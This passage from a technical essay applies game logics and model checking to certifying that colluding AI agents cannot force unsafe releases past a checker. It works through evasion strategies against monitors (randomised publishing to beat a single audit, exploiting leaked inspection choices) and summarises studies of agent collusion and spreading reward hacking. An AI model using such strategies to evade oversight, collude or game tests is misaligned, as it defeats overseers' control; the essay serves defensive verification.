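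An engineer who has only an ATL tool can also catch the retry problem by adding a fairness assumption that the checker does not inspect the same channel forever. The agents can then keep releasing on channel 1 until the checker inspects channel 2, so "the agents can force an unsafe release" becomes true. But fairness would not reveal the 1/2 probability of an unsafe release in the original pipeline, where the first caught release ends the game.

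### Concurrent stochastic games and their value

Calculating how likely the unsafe outcome is requires a model with probabilities. A concurrent stochastic game is a concurrent game structure whose transition function returns, for each combination of actions, a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. Strategies also return probability distributions, in their case over the available actions after each history. A deterministic strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on one action.

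Once C has fixed a strategy σ and the others have fixed a strategy τ, no choices are left and the system is an ordinary random process. The probability of reaching an unsafe state, Pr(σ, τ), is then a definite number. The value of the game at a state is

v = sup_σ inf_τ Pr(σ, τ)

Here inf_τ stands for the others' best defence against σ, and sup_σ for C's best choice of σ given that they will defend this way. The value is therefore the highest probability of harm that C can guarantee or approach arbitrarily closely. It is 1/2 for the pipeline as given and 1 with retries.

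The formula has C commit to a strategy before the others reply, which looks like the same bias as in ATL. With randomised strategies the order makes no difference:

sup_σ inf_τ Pr(σ, τ) = inf_τ sup_σ Pr(σ, τ)

This property is called determinacy, and *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) traces it to a theorem by Donald Martin. If the agents cannot guarantee a probability of U above some value, the checker can hold them to that value, or arbitrarily close to it. In the pipeline, the agents cannot force U and the checker cannot prevent it, but the agents can guarantee U with probability 1/2 and the checker can hold them to that probability.

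According to *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012), the side that wants to avoid the target always has an optimal strategy, which needs no memory but may need randomisation. Overseers can therefore get the best possible protection from some fixed rule for the checker. The side that wants to reach the target may only have strategies that come close to the value of the game.

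Small changes to the pipeline give very different values. In the versions below, the checker shuts the agents down after the first release it catches, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Version | Value of U |
|---|---|
| 100 channels, the checker inspects 99 per round | 1/100 |
| 2 channels, the checker inspects 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 channels, shutdown after the third caught release | 7/8 |
| 100 channels, the checker inspects 1 | 99/100 |
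| 2 channels, unlimited retries | 1 |

ATL gives the same two answers in every row: the agents cannot force an unsafe release and the checker cannot prevent one. In a model with deterministic transitions, the two verdicts therefore say this much about the value and no more:

| ATL verdicts | Value of U |
|---|---|
| The others can prevent U | 0 |
| Neither side can guarantee its goal | above 0, possibly 1 |
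| C can force U | 1 |

The middle row holds because C always has some chance of reaching U when the prevention certificate fails. The search for ⟨⟨others⟩⟩G safe removes a state when, for each action of the others, C has some reply that leads out of the remaining set. C does not know which action the others are taking, but if it chooses one of its m joint actions at random, it picks such a reply with probability at least 1/m. With n states, C needs at most n such picks in a row, so it reaches U with probability at least (1/m)ⁿ. That probability may be tiny, but no overseer can reduce it to zero.

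Prevention certificates do not share the weakness of inability certificates. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that, for goals of the form "always safe", a side that can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 also has a deterministic strategy that succeeds on every run. So when ATL model checking shows that the checker can prevent harm, the result also covers agents that choose their actions at random.

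### Sure, almost sure and limit sure

C can win a game of reaching a target in three senses, and an inability certificate rules out only the most demanding one. De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish them as follows.

| C wins | Meaning | Example | Time until U |
|---|---|---|---|
| surely | every run reaches U | pipeline with a maintenance mode | at most as many rounds as there are states |
| almost surely | U has probability 1 | pipeline with retries | no fixed limit, but a finite average (two rounds with a common coin) |
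| limit surely | C can bring the probability of U as close to 1 as it likes | hide-or-run | the average may grow without limit as the probability approaches 1 |

Hide-or-run, which Kiefer and colleagues credit to Kumar and Shiau (1981), is another snowball fight. One player hides behind a hill and wants to get home, and the other has a single snowball. In each round, the first player hides or runs while the second waits or throws. The first player loses if they run when the second throws, but gets home if they run when the second waits. If the second player throws while the first is hiding, the first can then get home safely.

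In an oversight version, a company might have only one surprise audit. In each round, the agents either behave or publish something unreviewed. If the audit catches them publishing, the game ends. If it happens in a round when they behave, the company has used its only audit. Suppose the agents publish with probability 1/1000 in each round. Whenever the audit happens, it catches them with probability at most 1/1000, and if it never happens, they eventually publish. So they succeed with probability at least 99.9%.

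The agents can get as close as they like to a 100% chance of success, so the value is 1, but no strategy attains it. If they never publish before the audit, the company can hold the audit back forever and they never publish at all. If there is some first round in which they might publish, an audit in that round might catch them. Better odds also require a longer wait. If the company holds back, agents who publish with probability 1/1000 in each round wait a thousand rounds on average, and at one in a million they wait a million.

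A certificate that rules out only success with probability 1 can still be true when the agents can succeed with probability 99.9999%, which for a safety engineer is hardly different from 100%. The three notions coincide in turn-based games with deterministic transitions, so here too the problem comes from simultaneous choices.

All three have fast algorithms. The one for winning almost surely first finds the states in which the opponents can permanently keep C away from the target. It then rules out every action by C that risks entering one of these states, and repeats the search with the remaining actions.

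In the pipeline as given, the first trap is {H}. At N, both ways of picking matching channels could lead to H, so the algorithm forbids them. Only mismatched channels remain, and these keep the agents at N, so N is also a trap and the agents cannot win almost surely. In the version with retries, H cannot be reached from N. The checker cannot trap the agents at N either, because for each channel it might inspect, they have a joint action that leads to U. The algorithm therefore forbids nothing and reports that the agents win almost surely.

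De Alfaro and colleagues built the three notions into a logic called Randomized ATL, which has a separate version of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for each. Model checking takes time quadratic in the size of the model, compared with linear time for ATL. An engineer who already has a transition table can therefore find out with modest computation whether the value is 1. If it is, an inability certificate for that model should not reassure anyone.

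### A certificate with a number in it

Excluding a value of 1 is still a weak guarantee, since 99/100 would pass. Chen and Lu, in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm* (2007), put the threshold into the formula. In their logic, PATL,

⟨⟨C⟩⟩[F unsafe]≥d

means that C has a strategy, possibly randomised, that makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state at least d whatever the others do. The better certificate is the negation of this formula: C cannot reach U with probability d or more. In the pipeline as given it is true for d = 0.6 and false for d = 0.4. With retries, it is false for both.

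If the certificate shows that C cannot guarantee harm with probability d, then by determinacy the value of the game is at most d, and the others have a single strategy that keeps the probability of harm at or below d whatever C does. In the pipeline, the checker's strategy is to toss a fair coin in every round.

The threshold d needs care when it equals the value. Chen and Lu's algorithm treats "at least d" as "more than d", because in general C can only approach the value. At d = 1/2 it would report that the agents in the pipeline cannot reach 1/2, although they can do so by tossing a coin. In the audit game, the certificate for d = 1 is true but useless, because C can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. Bordais and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the states from which C can attain the value exactly, but it is simpler to choose a d clearly above the value.

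Using probabilities also makes the computation harder. Chatterjee and colleagues note that deciding whether the value exceeds a given threshold is in PSPACE, so polynomial memory is enough, but the known methods may take exponential time. The usual shortcut, value iteration, computes the highest probability that C can achieve within one round, then two, and so on. For the pipeline with retries, it produces 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Stopping early underestimates the danger, so an unsafe system could be certified as safe.

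Chatterjee and colleagues also improve a strategy for the checker step by step. Any strategy for the checker, even a poor one, gives a valid upper bound on the value. To compute this bound, the engineer fixes the strategy in the model and finds the best that the agents can do against it. Only C then has decisions left to make, so standard methods such as linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time. If the result is below d, the certificate holds, even if the exact value is unknown.

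Fixing the checker's behaviour is also the right way to model an overseer who does not play perfectly. Suppose the records show that the checker inspects channel 1 in 70% of rounds, with no pattern from one round to the next. Agents that always release on channel 2 then succeed with probability 0.7, although the value of the game, which assumes the best possible checker, is 1/2. The model can also represent a checker that gives in to persuasion 5% of the time, by treating this as a probability instead of a choice. But the certificate now depends on how the checker actually behaves, so the company has to measure that behaviour and renew the certificate when it changes.

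Simaitis's doctoral thesis later introduced rPATL, which extends PATL to express limits on quantities such as energy use, and implemented algorithms for it. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) combines PATL with the short lists of rules that NatATL uses. Its running example is a voting system with voters and coercers, in which actions can fail. For instance, a voter who tries to shred a receipt may leave it readable.

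In their results, if the coalition may use only deterministic lists of rules, model checking takes polynomial time for a program that can call a solver for NP problems. If the lists may contain probabilities, the best algorithm they give needs exponential memory. A check limited to deterministic lists would miss the attack on the pipeline with retries, because every deterministic plan fails there against some checker.

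## What must be assumed about what the agents know, remember and tell one another?

The inability certificate for the release pipeline assumes that the builder and the deployer don't know which channel the checker is about to inspect. If they knew, they could both pick the other channel and force an unsafe release in the first round. In the model they can't know, because all three parties choose at the same time. A real checker probably decides slightly earlier, and its decision then sits in a variable or a log file that an agent might be able to read.

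### Agents that cannot tell two states apart

An engineer can model this delay by splitting each round into two steps. At N, the checker commits to a channel, which takes the system to N1 or N2. The builder and the deployer then pick their channels.

| Current state | Both pick channel 1 | Both pick channel 2 | Different channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (checker will inspect channel 1) | H | U | N |
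| N2 (checker will inspect channel 2) | U | H | N |

In standard ATL, every agent sees the whole current state. The backward search adds N1 and N2 to {U} in its first round and N in its second, so the two agents can force an unsafe release.

*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) sets out the usual way to model agents that see only part of the state. For each agent, the model specifies which states look the same to it. The agent must have the same actions available in states that look the same, since otherwise it could use the available actions to tell them apart. Two histories look the same to an agent if they are equally long and their corresponding states look the same to it. A strategy is allowed only if it is uniform, meaning that it returns the same action after any two histories that look the same to the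 agent.

Suppose N1 and N2 look the same to both agents. Until the game ends, all histories of a given length look alike to them, so a joint strategy is a fixed list of channel choices, one pair per round. For every such list there is a run on which the checker inspects the deployer's channel each time. The agents therefore cannot force U, so the certificate holds again.

A leaked observation can change this, and it matters which agent receives it.

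| Who learns the checker's choice before acting | Can the agents force U? | Value of U |
|---|---|---|
| neither agent | no | 1/2 |
| only the deployer, who cannot tell the builder in time | no | 1 |
| both agents, or one who can tell the other in time | yes | 1 |

In the middle row, the deployer always opens the uninspected channel, so the checker never catches a release. The builder tosses a coin and matches the deployer half the time, and after a mismatch they try again, so the unsafe release happens with probability 1. The ATL verdict is still "cannot force", because the checker might inspect the builder's channel in every round. If the deployer can send the builder one message per round, that possibility disappears. An engineer who models what each agent can see but ignores what the agents can tell one another may certify a system that two cooperating agents can break immediately.

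### Why the backward search no longer works

Suppose the system is in N1 but the agents do not know it. If they both pick channel 2, they reach U, so they have a uniform strategy that works, though they cannot know that it does. Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, call this objective ability. Subjective ability requires the same strategy to succeed from every other state the agents cannot rule out as well, and here it fails from N2.

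Subjective ability implies objective ability, so a certificate that rules out objective ability is stronger than one that rules out only subjective ability. It also makes more sense for AI agents, which may act on a plan without knowing why it works. Bulling and Jamroga give as examples a robot that runs its manufacturer's program and a student who follows a supervisor's hint. An AI agent might likewise get its plan from another agent or find it by luck.

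The backward search assumes that C can force U from a state exactly if the state is already unsafe or C can ensure that the next state is one from which it can force U. In the split pipeline, the agents have objective ability in both N1 and N2, and N always leads to one of these, so the search would add N. But the plan for N1 is to pick channel 2 and the plan for N2 is to pick channel 1, and no uniform strategy combines them. Bulling and Jamroga show the same failure with a man at a shooting gallery who wants to hit a rubber duck after somebody else has put it in one of two closed cells.

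Memory also matters when agents lack full information. With full information, a coalition that remembers nothing can force just as much as one that remembers everything. But a checker might inspect one channel for a whole day and announce it in a morning notice that disappears before the agents upload anything. Only an agent that remembers the notice then knows which channel is being inspected. The verdict is "cannot force" for a pair of agents without memory, which react only to the current state, but it changes to "can force" if each agent has a file for notes.

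### A problem that no algorithm can solve in general

ATL model checking is undecidable for agents that see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, a combination called imperfect information with perfect recall. Alur and colleagues stated this result in their original work on ATL, relying on a personal communication from Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published the first proof in 2011.

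The proof starts from Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. No program can decide for every such machine whether it will ever halt. For any Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea build a concurrent game structure with three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 can keep the label "ok" true forever if and only if the machine never halts.

Agent 3's choices determine whether a run represents a cell of the tape or the gap between two neighbouring cells. Agent 1 cannot distinguish the run for a cell from the run for the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot distinguish the run for that gap from the run for the next cell. Each agent must act the same way in runs it cannot distinguish, so what agent 1 does at a cell determines what it does at the gap, and agent 2 carries the information on to the next cell. Any wrong action leads to an error state, so the only way to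 keep "ok" true is to reproduce the machine's computation step by step across the whole tape. Once the machine halts, no correct action is left. An algorithm for model checking would therefore also decide which machines halt.

Dima and Ţiplea point out that the strategies in the proof are easy to compute. The difficulty arises because the two partners have different partial views. Dima and Ţiplea's formula, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, happens to have the form of a prevention certificate for two overseers who each see only part of the system.

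A program can at least search for attacks that would refute an inability certificate. Over a fixed number of rounds there are finitely many histories, so there are finitely many uniform strategies to try. If C can force U, it can do so within some fixed number of rounds, because each state has only finitely many possible successors. A program that tries one round, then two, then three will therefore eventually find any attack that exists. If there is no attack, the search never ends, so it can't give the company the certificate it wants. With a finite horizon, such as a session of twenty rounds, the search does end, but the number of strategies grows extremely fast with the number of rounds.

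Several restrictions make the problem decidable:

- **No memory.** There are only finitely many memoryless strategies. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2022) give the complexity as Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means polynomial time for a program that can call a solver for NP problems. A fixed amount of memory reduces to this case if the engineer adds the contents of the memory to the state.
- **Ordered views.** Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove decidability for agents with hierarchical observations. This means that the agents can line up so that each sees everything the next one sees. The two agents in Dima and Ţiplea's proof cannot, because each sees something that the other misses.
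- **Pooled views.** If the members of C share everything they observe, they act like one agent. A program can then keep track of the set of states that this agent considers possible, which may take exponential time because n states have 2ⁿ subsets. Dima, Enea and Guelev, in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, present a variant of ATL for such communicating coalitions.

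*Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable* shows that ATL model checking remains undecidable for agents with perfect recall even when they act only on what is common knowledge in the coalition.

### Which way to err

An engineer can still certify the system without an exact description of what the agents know, as long as the description errs on the side of safety.

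An inability certificate is a claim that no strategy in some set forces U. Leaving strategies out makes the claim easier to prove but weaker. A certificate restricted to uniform strategies does not cover an agent that reads a log it was not supposed to see. One restricted to memoryless strategies does not cover an agent that keeps notes, and one restricted to deterministic strategies does not cover an agent that calls a random-number generator. Adding strategies to the set is safe, because if nothing in the larger set forces U, nothing in the smaller set does either.

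The safe direction of error is reversed for a prevention certificate, because it claims that the overseer has a strategy that works. An engineer who assumes that the overseer knows, remembers or communicates more than it does may find a strategy that the real overseer cannot carry out.

| | Safe assumption about C in an inability certificate | Safe assumption about the overseer in a prevention certificate |
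|---|---|---|
| Information | C sees the whole state | it sees only what its logs and sensors really show |
| Memory | C remembers everything | it remembers only what it reliably stores |
| Communication | the members of C share everything | overseers share only what working channels carry |
| Randomness | C can toss coins | it can toss coins only if the agents cannot predict the result |

If C is assumed to have full information, the backward search can be used again and runs in linear time, and assuming perfect memory as well does not increase that time. ATL\*AS, the tool by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, already assumes both, since its strategies may depend on the entire history of states. Randomness still requires the probabilistic methods, except where a prevention certificate holds.

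Assuming that agents have full information causes false alarms. Suppose an agent could cause harm by entering a 128-bit password that it does not know. With full information, the agent reads the password from the state, so the model checker reports that it can force U, although a real agent would practically never guess the password. The same false alarm arises for any protection that depends on a secret. The engineer can respond by removing the action "enter the correct password" from the model and recording the secrecy of the password as an assumption that somebody has to guarantee. Another option is to treat C as one agent with pooled views and perfect memory, provided that the model includes everything the members might observe. For the undecidable case, *Reasoning About Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* offers an approximate procedure. It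 looks for parts of the model in which parts of the formula are decidable, then combines the results with an ordinary temporal-logic check.

The alarm for the split pipeline is closer to a real one than the password alarm, because agents that cannot see the checker's commitment still succeed with probability 1/2. Agents that can see it fail to force U only if the checker has, in every round, a commitment that is safe whatever they do next. A prevention certificate in the original pipeline, where all three choose at once, requires the same condition. So an engineer who gives the overseer's choice its own state and lets C see it turns the weaker certificate into the stronger one. The version with a queue, in which the agents commit first, meets this condition, but the original pipeline does not.

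But the queue works only if the checker can see which channel a release is on. If all the entries in the queue look the same to it, "inspect the channel of the release" is not a uniform strategy, and the checker has to guess. A standard ATL tool would still issue the prevention certificate, because it assumes that the checker has full information too. The remedy is again to fix the checker's behaviour in the model, using a rule that depends only on what the checker actually sees, and to verify that no run is unsafe. That check is an ordinary search through the reachable states, so an engineer can obtain either certificate without solving the undecidable problem. However, the cautious version will sometimes fail where an exact check would have succeeded.

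Full information covers only what is in the model, so it does not help if the model has a structural error, such as leaving out an action the agents can take.

### One check for every smaller coalition

As the example of the builder and the deployer showed, an inability certificate for a coalition covers every smaller coalition within it. A smaller coalition's plan must work whatever the outsiders do, so it still works if some of them join, and the larger coalition can force at least as much. Ten agents form 1,023 different coalitions, and one check of all ten together covers them all.

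This argument holds for full information and for objective ability. It can fail for subjective ability as Bulling and Jamroga define it, because their definition counts a starting state as possible if at least one member cannot rule it out. Adding a poorly informed member can add states from which the plan must also work, so the larger coalition may seem weaker. This is another reason to base a certificate on objective ability.

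The cautious choice is therefore to put every AI agent into C, including any AI overseer. In the release pipeline, however, the certificate then fails. To get a certificate, the company has to leave the checker out of C and justify doing so. It might argue that the checker is a fixed program with no choices, or that it is an AI agent with a separate job and no contact with the other two. Recent evidence about language-model agents is mostly relevant to the second argument.

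### Coalitions that nobody planned

Bulling and Jamroga note that ATL does not specify how the members of C coordinate. If several joint strategies work, the members are assumed to settle on the same one, even if they have never met. This assumption is less far-fetched than it sounds, and it errs on the safe side for a certificate because it can only overstate what C can do.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that can read each other's code and search for proofs about what the other will do. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate without exchanging messages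 if their proof searches can run long enough. Switching to a program that defects would not help, because the other copy would then find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. Duclaux and colleagues formalized this theory in the proof assistant Lean and extended it to programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, where cooperation stands for collusion, more transparency led to more cooperation. These are small abstract programs, but agents built on the same language model also have some knowledge of one another, and blocking their messages does not remove it.

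Separation can also fail in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents running in separate sandboxes came to coordinate their work over several days. An engineer who had modelled each sandbox as a coalition of one would not have checked what the agents could do together.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents collude when they get the chance. The agents worked towards a common team objective in scheduling meetings, allocating software tickets or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. In the main experiment, two of the agents also had a private channel, but their instructions were the same as everyone else's. Nakamura and colleagues measured how much better each agent could have done by changing only its own choice,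 and compared the average for the pair with the average for the rest. A lower average for the pair meant it had an advantage. A language model also read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with teams that had no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Pair told to maximize its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
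| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models show a propensity to collude without being told to. The 11 models that showed a rise are weak support for this, because any rise above zero counted. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. They also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. The second column is more convincing evidence that agents readily form a coalition once their instructions encourage it.

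COLOSSEUM also found that some agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose actions that were not collusive, so messages alone are a poor guide to who is in the coalition. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims much more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. An engineer using ATL would expect this, since what a coalition can force depends on the actions available to its members. The audit assumes that the coalition's members are known, which a company usually cannot assume.

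Groups of agents may also keep changing. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), agents sorted themselves into teams in 2,400 episodes. With standard prompts, only 41.8% of the resulting groupings were stable, meaning that no agent would rather have joined a different team. Another prompting method raised this to 73.2%. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

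*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

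When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

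Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

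These agents copied one another rather than carrying out a joint plan, and each could have cheated without help. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But for gpt-5.6-luna, testing each agent on its own would have been badly misleading about which agents belong in C. An inability certificate for the whole team covers imitation as well as conspiracy, because it applies however the agents come to adopt a joint strategy.

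One of Vaid's experiments gives some support for leaving an AI checker out of the coalition. A reviewer built on gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the workers, read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. But the reviewer judged single pieces of code, and nobody tried to persuade it. A company that leaves its AI checker out of the coalition on this evidence is relying on a measured tendency, so it would be safer to model the checker as sometimes failing.

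## Does the verdict survive when the model omits an action or a transition?

One wrong entry in the transition table can make an inability certificate false. The table for the release pipeline has eight entries for state N, one for each combination of choices by the builder, the deployer and the checker. When the builder and deployer both pick channel 1 and the checker inspects it, the table gives H as the next state. If the real scanner for channel 1 is broken and lets every release through, that entry should be U. The builder and deployer can then force an unsafe release by both picking channel 1, because neither of the checker's options stops them.

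A missing action can also make the verdict wrong. Suppose the company's server still has a third channel from an old project, and the checker cannot inspect it. If both agents have access, they can release on channel 3 in the first round. The backward search would find this plan immediately, but only if the engineer had included the channel in the table.

These errors are structural, meaning they concern which actions or transitions exist. (A transition that exists but rarely happens calls for a model with probabilities.) The number of wrong entries is a poor guide to whether the certificate fails. If the server has 98 extra channels that the checker can inspect, the table lacks 999,992 entries for N, yet the certificate is still true, because the checker can always inspect the channel that the deployer opens. The broken scanner changes only one of eight entries, and the certificate fails.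 Because the verdict is either true or false, calling a model "nearly right" means nothing until somebody specifies which differences are harmless.

### Errors in the safe direction

For an inability certificate, it matters whose powers the engineer got wrong.

| Error in the model | Example | Is the certificate still reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| It omits an action that C really has | the forgotten third channel | no |
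| It gives C an action that C lacks | access that the company has already revoked | yes |
| It omits an action that the others really have | the checker can also freeze the server | yes |
| It gives the others an action that they lack | a scanner that nobody ever installed | no |

The reasoning is the same as for what the agents know and remember. Giving C extra strategies in the model, or giving the others fewer replies, only makes the certificate harder to obtain and causes some false alarms.

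This rule is enough when the model and the system have the same states. But a real release server has far more than three states, because its files, clocks and user accounts can be in many combinations. N stands for all the combinations in which the agents are running and no unsafe release has happened. An engineer who merges states in this way needs a more general method of comparison.

### Alternating simulation

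In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, defined an order on models that takes account of who controls which choices. They called it alternating simulation. It uses a relation R that pairs states of the real system with states of the model. Written for concurrent game structures, R is an alternating simulation for the coalition C if two conditions are true whenever it pairs a real state s with a model state m:

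1. s and m have the same labels.
2. For every joint action a of C at s, C has a joint action a′ at m such that, for every reply b′ of the others at m, the others have a reply b at s for which R also pairs the two next states.

The model simulates the real system for C if some relation of this kind pairs their starting states. In symbols, with δ for the real transition function and δ′ for the model's, the second condition is

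∀a ∃a′ ∀b′ ∃b : R pairs δ(s, a, b) with δ′(m, a′, b′).

The order of the quantifiers expresses the rule from the table. Each of C's real actions must have a match in the model, so the model has to give C at least its real powers. Each reply the others have in the model must match a real one, so the model can give them no more than their real powers.

An inability certificate carries over from the model to the real system whenever the model simulates the system for C. Suppose C had a joint strategy that forces an unsafe state in the real system. C could then copy it in the model, beginning at the two starting states and playing the matching action a′ whenever the real strategy prescribes a. However the others reply in the model, condition 2 guarantees a reply in the real system that leads to another pair of states, so C can continue in the same way. Every model run produced by this copying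 therefore has a companion run in the real system that follows the original strategy. The companion run reaches an unsafe state at some step, and since paired states have the same labels, the model run is unsafe at that step too. C could therefore force an unsafe state in the model, which contradicts the certificate.

Alur and colleagues also describe the comparison as a game with four moves per round. An antagonist tries to expose a difference, and a protagonist tries to hide it. With the broken scanner, the game is over in one round:

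1. The antagonist picks channel 1 for both agents in the real system.
2. The protagonist picks a joint action for the agents in the model, say channel 1 for both.
3. The antagonist lets the checker inspect channel 1 in the model, which leads to H.
4. The protagonist has to find a reply in the real system that leads to a state without the label "unsafe", but both replies lead to U.

The protagonist would also lose with any other choice in the second move, because in the model the checker has a safe reply to all four joint actions.

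The same test detects a bad merger of states. Suppose the real server has the maintenance mode in which the checker does not run, and the engineer modeled both this mode and normal operation as N. R would then have to pair maintenance mode with N. No alternating simulation contains that pair, because the agents can force U in one step from maintenance mode but not from N.

A program can compute the relation in polynomial time by starting with all pairs of states that have the same labels and repeatedly deleting those that violate condition 2. But it needs a transition table for both sides, and nobody has one for the real server, so the check is useful for comparing two models, such as a large one that a script generated from the server's configuration files and a small one that people can read. The engineer still has to argue in words that the conditions hold between the large model and the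 server itself.

A failed comparison does not prove that the certificate is wrong. Alur and colleagues consider the ATL\* formulas in which every ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ contains the coalition C and no other, and "not" occurs only in front of labels. They show that a model simulates a system for C exactly when every such formula that is true in the system is also true in the model. A certificate depends on only one of these formulas, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe, and the comparison may fail because of a different one. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) extends the simulation relation to models with probabilities.

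### The comparison depends on the coalition and on the certificate

Alur and colleagues prove that a model can simulate a system for each of two groups of agents without simulating it for the two groups together, so running the comparison for each agent separately is not enough.

The forgotten third channel is an example. For the builder alone, the two-channel model simulates the three-channel server, provided "unsafe" is the only label. When the builder uploads to channel 3 on the real server, the matching action in the model is an upload to channel 1. If the others then make the release unsafe in the model, they can do the same in reality by having the deployer open channel 3. If they keep it safe in the model, the real deployer can avoid matching the builder's channel from then on. So the builder gains nothing from channel 3 without the deployer's help, and by symmetry the deployer gains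 nothing from it without the builder's. But together they can force U on the real server and not in the model, and an engineer who compared the systems for each agent separately would miss this.

Passing the comparison for an inability certificate also doesn't establish the one that a prevention certificate needs. A prevention certificate's formula is about the agents outside C, so the roles are reversed, and the real system has to simulate the model for those agents. If the model and the real system have identical states, a cautious model that exaggerates C's powers and understates those of the others satisfies both comparisons. In general, though, one can succeed while the other fails.

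Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that the checker sees each release before choosing where to look, and adds an action "inspect the channel with the release" to the model. The real checker has only its two old options. For the builder and the deployer, this model still simulates the real pipeline, because whatever channel they release on, the new action leads to the same state as one of the two real options. The inability certificate therefore carries over. The prevention certificate does not, because the checker in the model can keep the system safe by using the new action in every round, while the real checker has to guess.

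### Two searches for every completion of a partial model

Engineers often know which parts of a model they are unsure about. If there are ten such parts, each with two possible versions, there are 1,024 complete models to check. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) describes a way to cover all of them with two checks.

A partial model contains may-transitions, which are possible as far as the engineer knows, and must-transitions, which are certain to be available. Filling in a missing fact can remove may-transitions or add must-transitions. A formula can be "true", "false" or "unknown" in the partial model. If it is "true" or "false", it has the same value in every completion of the model.

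For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe, an engineer can obtain the value by running the backward search twice:

- **The generous search** gives C every action it may have, and the others only those they certainly have. If C cannot force an unsafe state even so, the formula is "false", and this is an inability certificate for every completion.
- **The strict search** gives C only the actions it certainly has, and the others every action they may have. If C can force an unsafe state even so, the formula is "true".

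When the result of a combination of actions is uncertain, the generous search uses the result that favors C, and the strict search uses the result that favors the other agents. If the generous search finds an attack and the strict search does not, the formula's truth value is "unknown".

The copying argument explains why "false" is reliable. The generous version of the model overstates C's powers and understates those of the others, so it simulates every completion for C. For "true", every completion instead simulates the strict version.

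The method of de Alfaro and colleagues applies only to games in which the players take turns, but in the pipeline all three parties choose at the same time. *An Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ball and Kupferman, 2006) removes this restriction. In its models, each agent has some transitions that overestimate its power and others that underestimate it.

Now suppose the engineer has heard of channel 3 but is not sure who can use it. A release on channel 3 is unsafe unless the checker inspects it.

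| What the engineer knows about channel 3 | Generous search: can C force U? | Strict search: can C force U? | Value of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder may have access, the deployer certainly does not | no | no | false |
| Both may have access, and the checker can certainly inspect it | no | no | false |
| Both may have access, and the checker certainly cannot inspect it | yes | no | unknown |
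| Both certainly have access, and the checker may be able to inspect it | yes | no | unknown |
| Both certainly have access, and the checker certainly cannot inspect it | yes | yes | true |

In the first two rows, the company has its certificate and does not need to resolve the doubt. In the third row, the generous search finds a plan, a joint release on channel 3, so the engineer knows to check whether the deployer's permissions include that channel. If they do not, the value becomes "false". If they do, the company can obtain the certificate by revoking the permission. This helps considerably when the model contains ten doubts, since most of them may not affect the verdict.

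An attack that the strict search finds works in every completion, so the company should fix the system and not the model. Cautious modelling alone cannot guarantee that an attack is real, because if an engineer only exaggerates C's powers, an attack in the model could be a false alarm.

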